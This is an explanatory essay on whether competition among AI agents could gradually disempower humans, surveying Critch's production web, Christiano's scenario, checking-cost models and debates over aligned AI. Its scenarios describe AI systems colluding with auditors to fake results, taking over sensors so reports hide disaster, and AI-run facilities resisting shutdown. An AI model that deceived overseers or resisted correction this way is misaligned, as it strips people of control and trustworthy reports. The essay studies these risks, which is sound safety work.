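# Could competition among AI systems leave humans without power?

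## What the question means and where it came from

Some researchers think that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. In their scenarios, many AI systems work for different owners and towards different goals. The systems compete, trade and sometimes form alliances, and the firms and governments that leave decisions to them outperform those that keep people in charge. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but after enough of them, people live off an economy that they no longer control and perhaps cannot take back. Most warnings about catastrophe from AI concern deliberate misuse, or a system that turns on its makers and grabs power quickly, but these scenarios require neither.

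The systems are *AI agents*, which carry out tasks such as buying, selling or managing over many steps with little supervision. An agent acts on behalf of a *principal*, which may be a person, a firm or a government. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system does what the relevant people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to economies and states as well as to machines. The relevant people for a purchasing agent are its principal, while for an economy they are everyone who lives in it. So it is conceivable that every agent is aligned but the economy they make up is not.

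### Many powers or one

A *multipolar scenario* is a future in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. The opposite is a *singleton*, a single agent or body with decisive control over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that a singleton could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic might qualify. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if it spreads everywhere and its followers enforce it.

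All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve even if they all want to. In a multipolar world, everyone might prefer a slower handover to AI, but no one can slow down alone without falling behind. A bad singleton, however, does damage everywhere at once, with no outside powers to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it an example.

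Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that human civilisation has always been multipolar, even during America's supposed unipolar moment after the Cold War, because other states and corporations could still check American power. A multipolar world in which AI systems make most of the decisions would be new. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. If so, a period of many competing AIs could be a stage on the way to one.

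### What counts as losing power

*Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes that matter to them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence. The economy grows fast, and people may live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but an increasing share of output goes to things no person asked for, such as computing facilities that serve other machines. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs within a rich economy. AI-run firms might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop providing goods for people because other customers pay more. Virtual entertainment could stay cheap and plentiful even when people can't afford necessities.

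*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment by the sort of power people lose. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the shape of civilisation. Bales drew up these categories for AI takeover, but they are useful here too. Relative disempowerment is roughly disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Neither form requires domination, because both can happen without AI systems giving people orders.

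People *depend* on AI systems when they could not stop using them without great loss. This does not by itself mean they are disempowered. A city's residents depend on its electricity grid in the same way, and they still have a say in how the grid runs, through the governments they elect. But dependence makes a later loss of influence much harder to repair.

The multipolar outcome is also easy to confuse with two others. In a takeover, AI systems actively seize power. In an extreme concentration of power, a few people, companies or states use AI to rule the rest, so some humans are still in charge. Bales has a third category, systemic control loss, in which "no human hand holds the wheel" and the interactions of many AI systems shape the world. In practice, these categories overlap. As Bales notes, a group of AI systems could far more easily seize a society that had already handed most decisions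 to AI, because they would already hold nearly all the power. A company that won the competition with its AI agents might look like a clear case of concentrated power until its owners tried to change course and found that their rivals would ruin them for it.

### Why economies serve people now

The worry assumes that people have some control to lose. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people exercise control both deliberately and without intending to. The deliberate ways include buying from some companies and boycotting others, going on strike, refusing to work for certain employers, giving to causes, and voting for governments that tax and regulate. People also influence what firms make without intending to, because production needs human labour. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their pay on what they want, so firms make those things. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers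 and baristas all help to get a cup of coffee to the customer, though most of them are looking after their own interests. States are similarly constrained because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues trace mass schooling and wider political rights partly to that need.

They put US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and the *labour share*, the fraction of national income paid to workers, at about 60%, which they call remarkably stable for over a century. On these figures, human wants drive most of demand and human work provides most of supply. But wages pay for much of the consumption, so if AI replaced labour, consumer spending's share of GDP would tend to fall along with the labour share, unless people drew an income from capital or the state.

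Neither number is quite as steady as it sounds. Consumer spending was 74% of GDP in 1929 and below 54% in 1942, when war production crowded it out, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025). Humans did not lose control in that period, since an elected government redirected the spending. The labour share is a more awkward case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series divides workers' compensation in that sector by the sector's output. Hiring Lab (2026) reported that this kind of measure fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gave 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, compared with 63.9% in early 2000. These levels are not directly comparable with the 60% because the sector is not the whole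 economy, but the decline is clear enough.

About ten of the eleven points lost since 2000 had gone by mid-2025, when AI agents still did little of the country's paid work, so this fall does not show that the scenario is already under way. The mid-2025 share was near 54%, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series shows the latest second-quarter share 1.8% below its level a year earlier. The labour share also measures what workers earn rather than whether production can do without them. A strike by workers who receive 53% of output stops a factory just as surely as a strike by workers who receive 64%. The argument depends on whether people are indispensable, and the labour share is a poor measure of that until it gets close to zero.

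One might also doubt that the indirect mechanism ever protected people very well, since slave economies needed their workers too. Kulveit and colleagues concede that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while depending on human labour. They claim only that such systems still needed people to function, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Reliance on labour limits how badly a society can treat its people as a whole, and AI could remove that limit.

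### How the idea developed

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about a single dominant AI, but one chapter covers multipolar outcomes, in which no single AI dominates. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the chapter's first part, the chapter assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights hold. Wages then fall to around the price of the substitutes, and all income goes to capital. People who own capital become very rich, and the rest may get by on charity or redistribution. The summary calls the economist Robin Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that many AIs are more likely than one.

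Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described one such world in detail. Its workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Employers can copy a trained em a million times, so ems displace people in most jobs, and the economy may double in size every few weeks. Humans can no longer earn wages. Their share of all wealth falls while their total wealth rises fast, and Hanson suggests that they might live like today's retirees, whom others rarely kill or rob. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson advised people to secure assets or insurance for such a future. The em era might last only a year or two, Hanson added, after which "something else may happen, I know not what", so the comparison with retirees would be tested only briefly.

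This is relative disempowerment, and it is debatable whether it is bad at all. When Hanson wrote of robots "sidelining ordinary humans", the economist Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2016) that this was a strange way to describe a great life for biological humans. He argued that robots would dominate humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. The comparison is fair as long as shareholders can dismiss the management, because otherwise their dividends depend on someone else's discretion.

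The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander addressed the same problem in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which grew out of a review of Hanson's book. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time for a sound commercial reason. Then an automated fund buys the company, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy grows enormously without serving anyone.

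Alexander mostly accepted the obvious objection, which is that the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to companies that sell to people, and every chain of ownership ought to end in a human shareholder. A closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that need only each other, would have to arise by accident. But small errors might add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the one below it wants, the last could end up very far from what the customer wants. Alexander did not predict this future, and expected a superintelligence to emerge from some laboratory before an economy could form around it.

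The AI researcher Andrew Critch took the idea further, crediting Alexander, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch focused on the cause, arguing that competitive pressure to produce leads to the same outcome regardless of which agents act on it. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off for a moment or different people take the lead. The post gives several versions of a story about a *production web*, a set of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input. The versions differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether banks fall behind or automate themselves, but people lose control in all of them. If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down any one AI system or company would not avert the outcome. Because Critch invented the stories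 and their endings, they cannot establish that the pressure is so strong, but they show that the argument does not depend on one sequence of events.

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state, largely to answer a natural objection to all of these versions, that voters would step in. They argue that firms that grow rich by replacing people would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, so people's loss of economic power would weaken the political power they might have used to regain it. Their account requires only steady improvement in AI, not a sudden jump in what it can do.

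### The links in the route

Five things have to happen for competition among AIs to leave people without power. If any one of them fails, the process may stop, or go no further than the milder, relative form. As an illustration, if each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would occur about 17% of the time. But Kulveit and colleagues deny that they are independent, arguing that a loss of influence in one area makes further losses elsewhere more likely. The overall probability therefore depends heavily on how much each one raises the chance of the others.

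1. Decisions move to AI. Firms, and later governments, that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not.
2. AIs stop serving people. Either the agents pursue goals that no principal chose, or they obey their principals and their competition still produces results that few people want.
3. People lose income and leverage. Their work loses its value, and what they own or could withhold does not make up for it.
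4. Rival AIs fail to restrain one another. They may join forces at people's expense, or drift into *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.
5. No one reverses it. Dependence makes withdrawal too costly, or governments act too late.

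## How competition moves decisions from people to AI

Competition can pressure a firm to let AI make decisions without human approval. Suppose two wholesalers sell the same machine parts, and each uses an AI agent to find suppliers and draft orders. The first has an employee approve each order, while the second lets its agent place orders itself. The second can promise a price and a delivery date within seconds, at any hour, and it pays nobody to approve orders, so it can charge slightly less. It will take business from the first unless its agent's mistakes cost it more than the approvals would have.

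The first wholesaler then has a reason to cut back its own review. It might first require approval only for orders above $10,000, later check just a random sample, and eventually look only at the monthly accounts. By the last stage, employees find out what the firm has bought only after it has paid, and they judge the agent by its profits, even though no manager ever decided to give up control of purchasing. The firm could bring the approvals back, but it would start losing customers again.

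The pressure is strong only where the agent is nearly as good as the people it replaces, customers care about speed or price, and decisions are what slows the business down. A builder whose agents negotiate contracts in seconds still waits for concrete to cure and for a planning permit. If decisions take up a tenth of a project's time, instant decisions shorten it by a tenth at most. In share trading, by contrast, the decision is nearly the whole job. At automated trading firms, people set limits on the system instead of approving individual orders. Kulveit and colleagues name trading, logistics and product recommendation as areas where firms have already delegated some choices, though they think individual people still guide most economic activity.

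A firm can also keep requiring a person's approval after it has become largely a formality. An employee who approves 400 orders a day is unlikely to read them all. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in an August 2026 position paper that repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may lead people to pay less attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). If so, a count of the firms that keep a "human in the loop" will overstate how many decisions people make.

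### Four incentives to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would hand over authority as AI improves. The first is the competitive pressure that the wholesalers face. The researchers expect AI systems eventually to predict markets better than people do, and to make faster and better decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. That would weaken the case for human review. While people are the better judges, review takes time but saves money. Once the system is better, review still takes time, and a reviewer who overrules the system will often make the decision worse.

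AI labour is also easy to copy. A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, while a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. The copies can work anywhere, around the clock, and the firm can update them all at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to prefer companies that can grow this way. A drawback they do not dwell on is that every copy makes the same mistakes. A hundred copies of one agent might all misread a contract in the same way on the same day, which would rarely happen with a hundred human buyers.

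The third incentive is lighter regulation. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions, meet safety standards and collect income tax. A firm that uses software must still honour its contracts and obey consumer law, so Kulveit and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that AI systems work in a "regulatory vacuum". But firms pay no payroll tax on an AI agent's work, so a firm may save money by replacing an employee with an agent that is no more productive.

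The last, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI can do the job. If students expect software to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and firms will spend less on teaching it. Skilled people then become scarcer and more expensive, which gives employers more reason to automate. This could have happened in radiology, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once warned that medical schools should stop training radiologists. If they had all stopped, hospitals would now have fewer radiologists and a stronger reason to rely on software, whether or not it was ready.

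Only the first of these reasons depends on competition. A monopoly would also like workers it can copy, who carry no payroll tax and are easier to find than trained people. So weaker competition would not by itself stop firms from delegating decisions to AI, although a firm without rivals could afford to keep people in charge if its owners wanted to.

### When checking costs more than doing

None of this explains why a firm would let agents act unchecked when it knows that they make serious mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an explanation. Their model gives every task two costs:

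*cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

*cost to check = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience*

Complexity here means roughly how many things one must measure to do the task well. The available knowledge includes public information and the firm's own data. More computing power and more data therefore make every task cheaper to automate.

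Nothing similar pushes down the cost of checking. Errors can take milliseconds to show, as when a program fails to compile, or years, as with an investment in a start-up. This delay matters because whoever vouches for the work is answerable for it until the outcome is known. Veterans can often foresee how something will turn out, but they are expensive. An expert with twice the experience checks the work in half the time, but if that expert earns three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

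The two costs sort all work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check the output in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs with higher stakes, more of their work falls into the Runaway Risk Zone. They track the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap can understate the problem. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 35% meet both conditions. The gap is then only 10 points, but 25% of all tasks are cheap to automate and too costly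 to check.

Firms use agents for such tasks anyway because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a human check costs the wholesaler $40 per order, and one unchecked order in 1,000 does $100,000 of damage, an average of $100 per order. If the firm bears a quarter of the damage, a check that catches every error saves it $25 but costs it $40. The firm does better to stop checking, even though this leaves society $60 worse off per order. A careful rival that keeps checking has costs $15 higher per order. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of deployment "privately rational" and the harm it spreads to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They fear an economy in which measured output soars while much of it fails to do what anyone wanted.

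They also argue that the gap tends to widen. Experts who check an agent's work leave a record of their judgements that firms can use to train the next agent, so they help to automate their own jobs. The junior jobs in which people used to gain experience also disappear, which leaves fewer experts to do the checking. A firm could have one AI check another, but if both learned from similar data, they are likely to miss the same errors, and the firm would then be certifying the work without making it safer.

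Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. It treats agents' unchecked work as pure waste, although an agent that no one checks may still do the job properly nearly every time, as it does in 999 of the wholesaler's 1,000 orders. The argument about incentives still holds, because it needs only rare, expensive errors that someone else pays for. The second assumption is closer to a definition. When a check becomes routine enough for a machine to do, such as an automatic test of a program, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of checking. Human checking is then bound to be the bottleneck, because "checking" covers only what machines cannot yet check. Finding out how much work that leaves for people, and whether the amount is growing, takes evidence from outside the model.

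### The production web

Andrew Critch's production web story shows where this might lead if nothing interrupts it. The first version, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies build it into management assistants, which study a company's cash flows, messages and staff relationships, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct staff with almost no help and can even settle some quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that automate little begin to fall behind.

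In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies make deals faster and more inventively, and soon many of their deals are with one another. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity, a site and some 3D printers to start with. Together these companies can keep operating without outside input. One develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

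People benefit for a while, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. Each company is loosely trying to maximise production in its industry, but its actual objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, set during the years when developers tuned the software for good business results. Banks with human managers are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts are little help, because antitrust policy focuses on consumer welfare and consumers are getting cheap goods.

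Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then their facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to shut down. The companies no longer have to appease people, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

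The second version ends the same way, but coding assistants come first. They replace engineers, sometimes up to the chief technology officer, and some companies use them to build negotiating software that wins more deals. Later, a company in the web develops a management assistant that decides what to build next and passes instructions to the coding software.

The third version has more capable institutions. Some banks automate and keep up with the companies' transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or become less important. When people appeal to officials to shut the web down, governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

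The three versions end the same way no matter who takes which step, so Critch calls what drives them a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Critch attributes this robustness to a control loop, a feedback mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. Here the loop is the competitive pressure to produce. If a company refuses to automate its management, its customers move to one that has. If the banks are too slow, either they speed up or something else replaces them. So one can predict that people will lose these roles without knowing in what order or to whom.

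Someone who blames the agents will try to give each of them a strong preference against marginalising people, while someone who blames the process will try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

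The control loop explains the early part of the story better than the end. Competition gives companies a reason to automate management and to trade with whoever answers fastest. It does not obviously give them a reason to defend their factories against their own shareholders or to use up the oxygen. They would do that only if their objectives already differed from what people want, and Critch and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether such a difference would arise if the AIs obeyed their owners. Competition also does not always lower safety standards. Critch cites work by Hunt (2020) showing that companies have sometimes raced to the top on safety, or to the middle, and that the effects of competition probably vary by industry.

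### When people can judge only by results

Christiano published a similar story in 2021, prompted partly by Critch's. In it, AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, design new factories and the robots in them, and invest based on forecasts and audits by other AI systems. The firms compete in ordinary ways. In reply to a reader, Christiano gave the example of marketing AIs for McDonald's and Burger King competing for the same customers.

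In this story, people first lose the ability to judge factory designs and investment plans on their merits. These become too complicated, so people look at results instead, such as whether the company pays its shareholders, whether customers like the product, and whether the account balance goes up. At first, people can see when this goes wrong. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with auditors to report a strong quarter when the factory had no revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds that come to light later, adding sensors, and auditing the auditors. Each repair works but makes the whole system harder to understand.

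In one scenario, chief executives still decide what to delegate, but they get their talking points from AI assistants. For some time, people understand enough to stop delegating. They continue because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and because life is improving by every measure available to them. Eventually, AI systems trained to ensure that reports never show trouble take over the sensors and the reporting, so the reports remain perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

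Competition drives people out in Critch's production web, whereas in Christiano's story it mainly stops them from slowing down. The damage in Christiano's story comes from AI systems that pursue good-looking results after people can no longer tell whether the results are good or only reported as good. This is the Runaway Risk Zone spread across a whole economy. The wholesaler that looks only at its monthly accounts is therefore in a weaker position than it seems, because the agent that does the buying may also be supplying the figures.

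Christiano did not mean the story as a forecast. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the change might take from three to 30 years and set the story near the fast end. He added that a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

### What firms have handed over so far

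Delegation to AI has gone furthest in software development, and Google has published figures for it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve the code. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two figures measure different things, and the second counts a corrected typo the same as a new security system. Even so, they suggest that AI has taken over writing code much faster than deciding what to write.

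Google DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress at that point. Weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. An AI system can contribute a great deal to this work while people still choose the direction. But the 88% share describes one moment and could fall quickly, and the laboratories are the firms with the most to gain if it does.

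Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that AI has made writing code faster and that human review is now the bottleneck for software teams, as one would expect from the model of Catalini and colleagues. Firms can respond by investing in better review or by reviewing less. The argument that competition removes people from decisions assumes that enough firms will choose to review less.

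Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing for a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the uses they examined, workers moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, now supervise a chatbot instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who went from operating mills by hand to overseeing computer-controlled ones.

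Most uses were modest, such as speeding up near-routine work or helping novices in an unfamiliar field. One use comes closer to handing over judgement. When a process requires staff to consult several specialists, some companies use AI to predict what the specialists would have said, based on their past work. The specialists' past views still shape the outcome, but nobody has asked them about the current case.

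Armstrong and Shah found large differences in how companies used AI and no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. They conclude that employers have wide discretion, and they reject the view that firms can only react to AI as an outside force. Their findings are evidence against competitive pressure so strong that every firm must already use AI in the same way. They are weaker evidence against the slower process that Critch describes, in which firms choose freely and the market later removes those that chose badly, because one would expect the same variety before the market had removed those firms. The interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* (2026), so they also predate the most capable agents.

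Later interviews point to a less visible handover from people to AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers 58 companies that use its AI system, Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. They are all Anthropic's customers, so they are probably keener on AI than most firms. Still, anticipatory disinvestment would show up inside a company as reduced hiring, and a workplace reorganised around AI is harder to change back than one where a few employees have a new tool.

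Employees also delegate work to AI without the firm deciding that they should. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Ethan Mollick on "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to do far more work and hide it from their managers. Their firm may believe they are making decisions that they have already handed to AI.

No one has yet shown that firms with less human review take business from firms with more, which is the most important step in the argument. Showing it would require several years of market-share data, which companies that are still experimenting cannot supply.

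### What could keep human review competitive

Human review survives competition if it saves a firm more than it costs. In the wholesaler's case, a check costs $40 and prevents $100 of damage on average, so a firm that bore more than 40% of the damage would keep checking for its own sake. Liability law can raise the firm's share. Catalini and colleagues recommend rules that make firms pay for rare, severe harms. They expect insurance to provide much of the everyday incentive to supervise agents, because an insurer that has to cover an agent's errors will charge more if nobody supervises it. Insurers can set such prices only if they know how often agents fail, so Catalini and colleagues also recommend standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit.

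Liability works less well when the harm is slow to appear, hard to trace, or greater than the firm's assets. It also depends on effective checks. If an agent's errors cause $100 of damage per order and tired reviewers catch only a third of them, a $40 check prevents about $33 of damage, so even a firm that bore all of the damage would drop it. The firm would then have to find a better check, or withdraw the agent if it saved less than $100 per order. Either might be a good result, but people who call for a human in the loop usually have something else in mind.

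Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. Airlines compete hard on price and have had autopilots since the 1950s, but they still pay pilots to supervise them because regulators require it, passengers expect it, and a crash is immediate, public and ruinous for the airline. In the model's terms, errors show quickly and the firm bears much of the loss. Few business decisions are like that. An AI agent that favours unreliable suppliers or misjudges lending risk may seem to perform very well for years.

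Customers could also demand human judgement and pay extra for it, as many might for a doctor or a lawyer. This protects people in businesses that sell to consumers. It does little further up the supply chain, where the buyer is another company that wants parts on time at the agreed price. If the buyer is an AI agent, it will pay for human review only when the person or company it acts for has told it to, or when review makes the parts more reliable.

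Firms may also have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Catalini and colleagues cite Athey and co-authors (2020), who found that when a firm gives an AI formal authority to decide, its employees have less reason to find out things the AI does not know. The firm can therefore do better by leaving the decision with people, even if the AI's predictions are more accurate. This holds only while employees can learn something useful that the AI cannot, and that advantage will shrink as AI agents see more of what goes on in a firm.

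The remaining option is to make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues put much of their hope in tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and in simulated practice that trains new experts faster. They expect some firms to compete on results that customers can trust, with people setting the goals, machines doing the work, and people checking it and taking responsibility for it. For the wholesaler, if a tool cut the cost of a reliable check from $40 to $20, the check would cost less than the $25 it saves, and the careful firm would have lower costs without any change in the law.

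## Whether AIs that obey their owners would still push people out

If every AI agent understood what its owners wanted and worked towards it even when nobody was watching, companies could stop checking their agents without risking actions that the owners would have vetoed. Competition would still remove managers, engineers and auditors from most decisions, since the agents are faster and cheaper. But the agents would be working for people, and it is hard to see how those people could end up without food or oxygen.

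If obedient AIs would serve people well even under fierce competition, the way to keep people from losing power to AIs is to make AI systems do what their users want. AI companies have commercial reasons to work on that anyway. But if competition would keep obedient AIs from serving people well, people could lose power even if every AI system did what its users wanted.

Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch argued about this in 2021 in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March. Both accepted that competition would produce automated companies that trade mostly with one another, but they disagreed about why such companies would stop serving people.

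### Where the profits go

In Critch's production web, each company ends up loosely trying to maximise production in its industry. Christiano asked why a company would have that goal if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate itself, join the web of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, because that is how it makes money. From outside, it would look much like a misaligned company until it used the money, which it would pay to its shareholders or invest to pay them more later. Christiano asked when such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and what its AI chief executive would be deciding then.

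He also thought the argument would apply equally to people. They already trade and compete, and those who produce a lot gain influence, yet most of what they make eventually turns into things people want. He saw no reason for that to change if machines took over the trading on behalf of the same people.

The end of the story puzzled him too. Its companies build factories and keep the electricity on while farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, so they are clearly good at getting what they need. Aligned companies would put the same effort into getting what their owners need. An aligned chief executive that saw a shortage coming would also explain it to the board, because the outcome would be a disaster by its own standards too. Another commenter added that many AI chief executives would probably reach this conclusion independently, and could approach one another with proposals for avoiding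 the disaster.

Each company's AI could serve its owners faithfully and all the owners could still end up worse off. Suppose 100 companies draw on the same aquifer. Pumping hard earns each company's owners $1 million a year but does $3 million of damage, shared equally among the owners of all 100 companies. A company's own owners bear only $30,000 of the damage it does, so an AI that works purely for them will pump hard. If all 100 companies do this, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $3 million. Only an agreement or a law would prevent the loss, even though every AI obeyed its owners perfectly. Christiano and Critch both knew that such situations exist, but Christiano expected aligned AIs to negotiate their way out of the serious ones, and Critch did not.

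### Why the board stops asking

Critch replied that the board itself would tell its AI chief executive to stop consulting it. At first, the AI meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway because "done is better than perfect". Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop together. Critch gave antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one reason.

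Critch also argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can build up. If each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what people care about, almost nothing would be left. This calculation assumes that nobody ever corrects the drift. If the board restored full alignment after every thousand decisions, the loss would never exceed about 10%. So this argument also depends on whether boards can keep checking.

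Critch thought AI companies would manage to negotiate simple objectives, such as how much to produce, but not complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. They would also negotiate badly over anything that would reduce production, including keeping people alive. Each company's board would approve its own small steps away from human interests while wishing everyone else would stop taking them.

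Christiano thought this described ordinary misalignment. He considered an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought that if an AI takes its owner's property and will return it only when someone checks every day, the AI is at fault. He argued that the AIs in Critch's story could do something much better for their owners, know it, and don't care. He concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the AIs are misaligned.

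This disagreement is partly about words. Critch would call an AI highly aligned if its board is content with its decisions given the competition it faces, and Christiano would not. But they also seem to have expected different things from the meetings with the board. A commenter suggested that if a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, then it was only slightly misaligned, and the harm comes from competition making even a two-day delay too long. If the correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, then the owners never had an AI that did what they wanted. The commenter guessed that Critch had in mind the quick correction and Christiano the one that took much more effort.

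The model of Catalini and colleagues supports Christiano's view here, because in it the cost of checking stays high while the cost of automation falls. But an AI might know which decisions its owners would care about and refer only those to them, which would take very little of the board's time. An AI that understood its owners well enough to be aligned in Christiano's sense should be able to do this.

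An obedient AI can still have poor judgement. Another commenter described two countries whose leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to help them but bargain badly. Each system recommends threats that would be carried out automatically, its leaders agree, and the threats trigger one another too quickly for anyone to step in. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and thought that an AI trusted with weapons should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might see the AI outperform them in many other areas and wrongly assume that it was good at bargaining too. This scenario seems a fair exception to Christiano's argument, though it leads to a sudden war rather than a slow loss of economic power.

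Shulman sided with Christiano overall. He thought AIs that try to help their users and do not lie to them would remove "a supermajority of the risk", partly because they would warn the few governments strong enough to stop a race. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would progressively loosen their control over technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by one system. These were personal estimates, and his had been higher three years earlier.

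### Share prices and shareholders

Christiano assumed that an aligned company benefits its shareholders. One commenter questioned whether companies try to do that even now. They generally try to raise their share price, and doing so can leave a shareholder worse off. A company may poison the town where the shareholder lives. It may make its customers, some of whom are also shareholders, dependent on it and then exploit them. Or it may ruin a competitor whose shares its shareholders also own, as people with diversified portfolios usually do.

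Suppose a saver holds $10,000 of shares in each of two airlines. One airline drives the other out of business, and the survivor's shares rise by half. The saver now has $15,000 instead of $20,000, although the surviving airline did exactly what its board asked.

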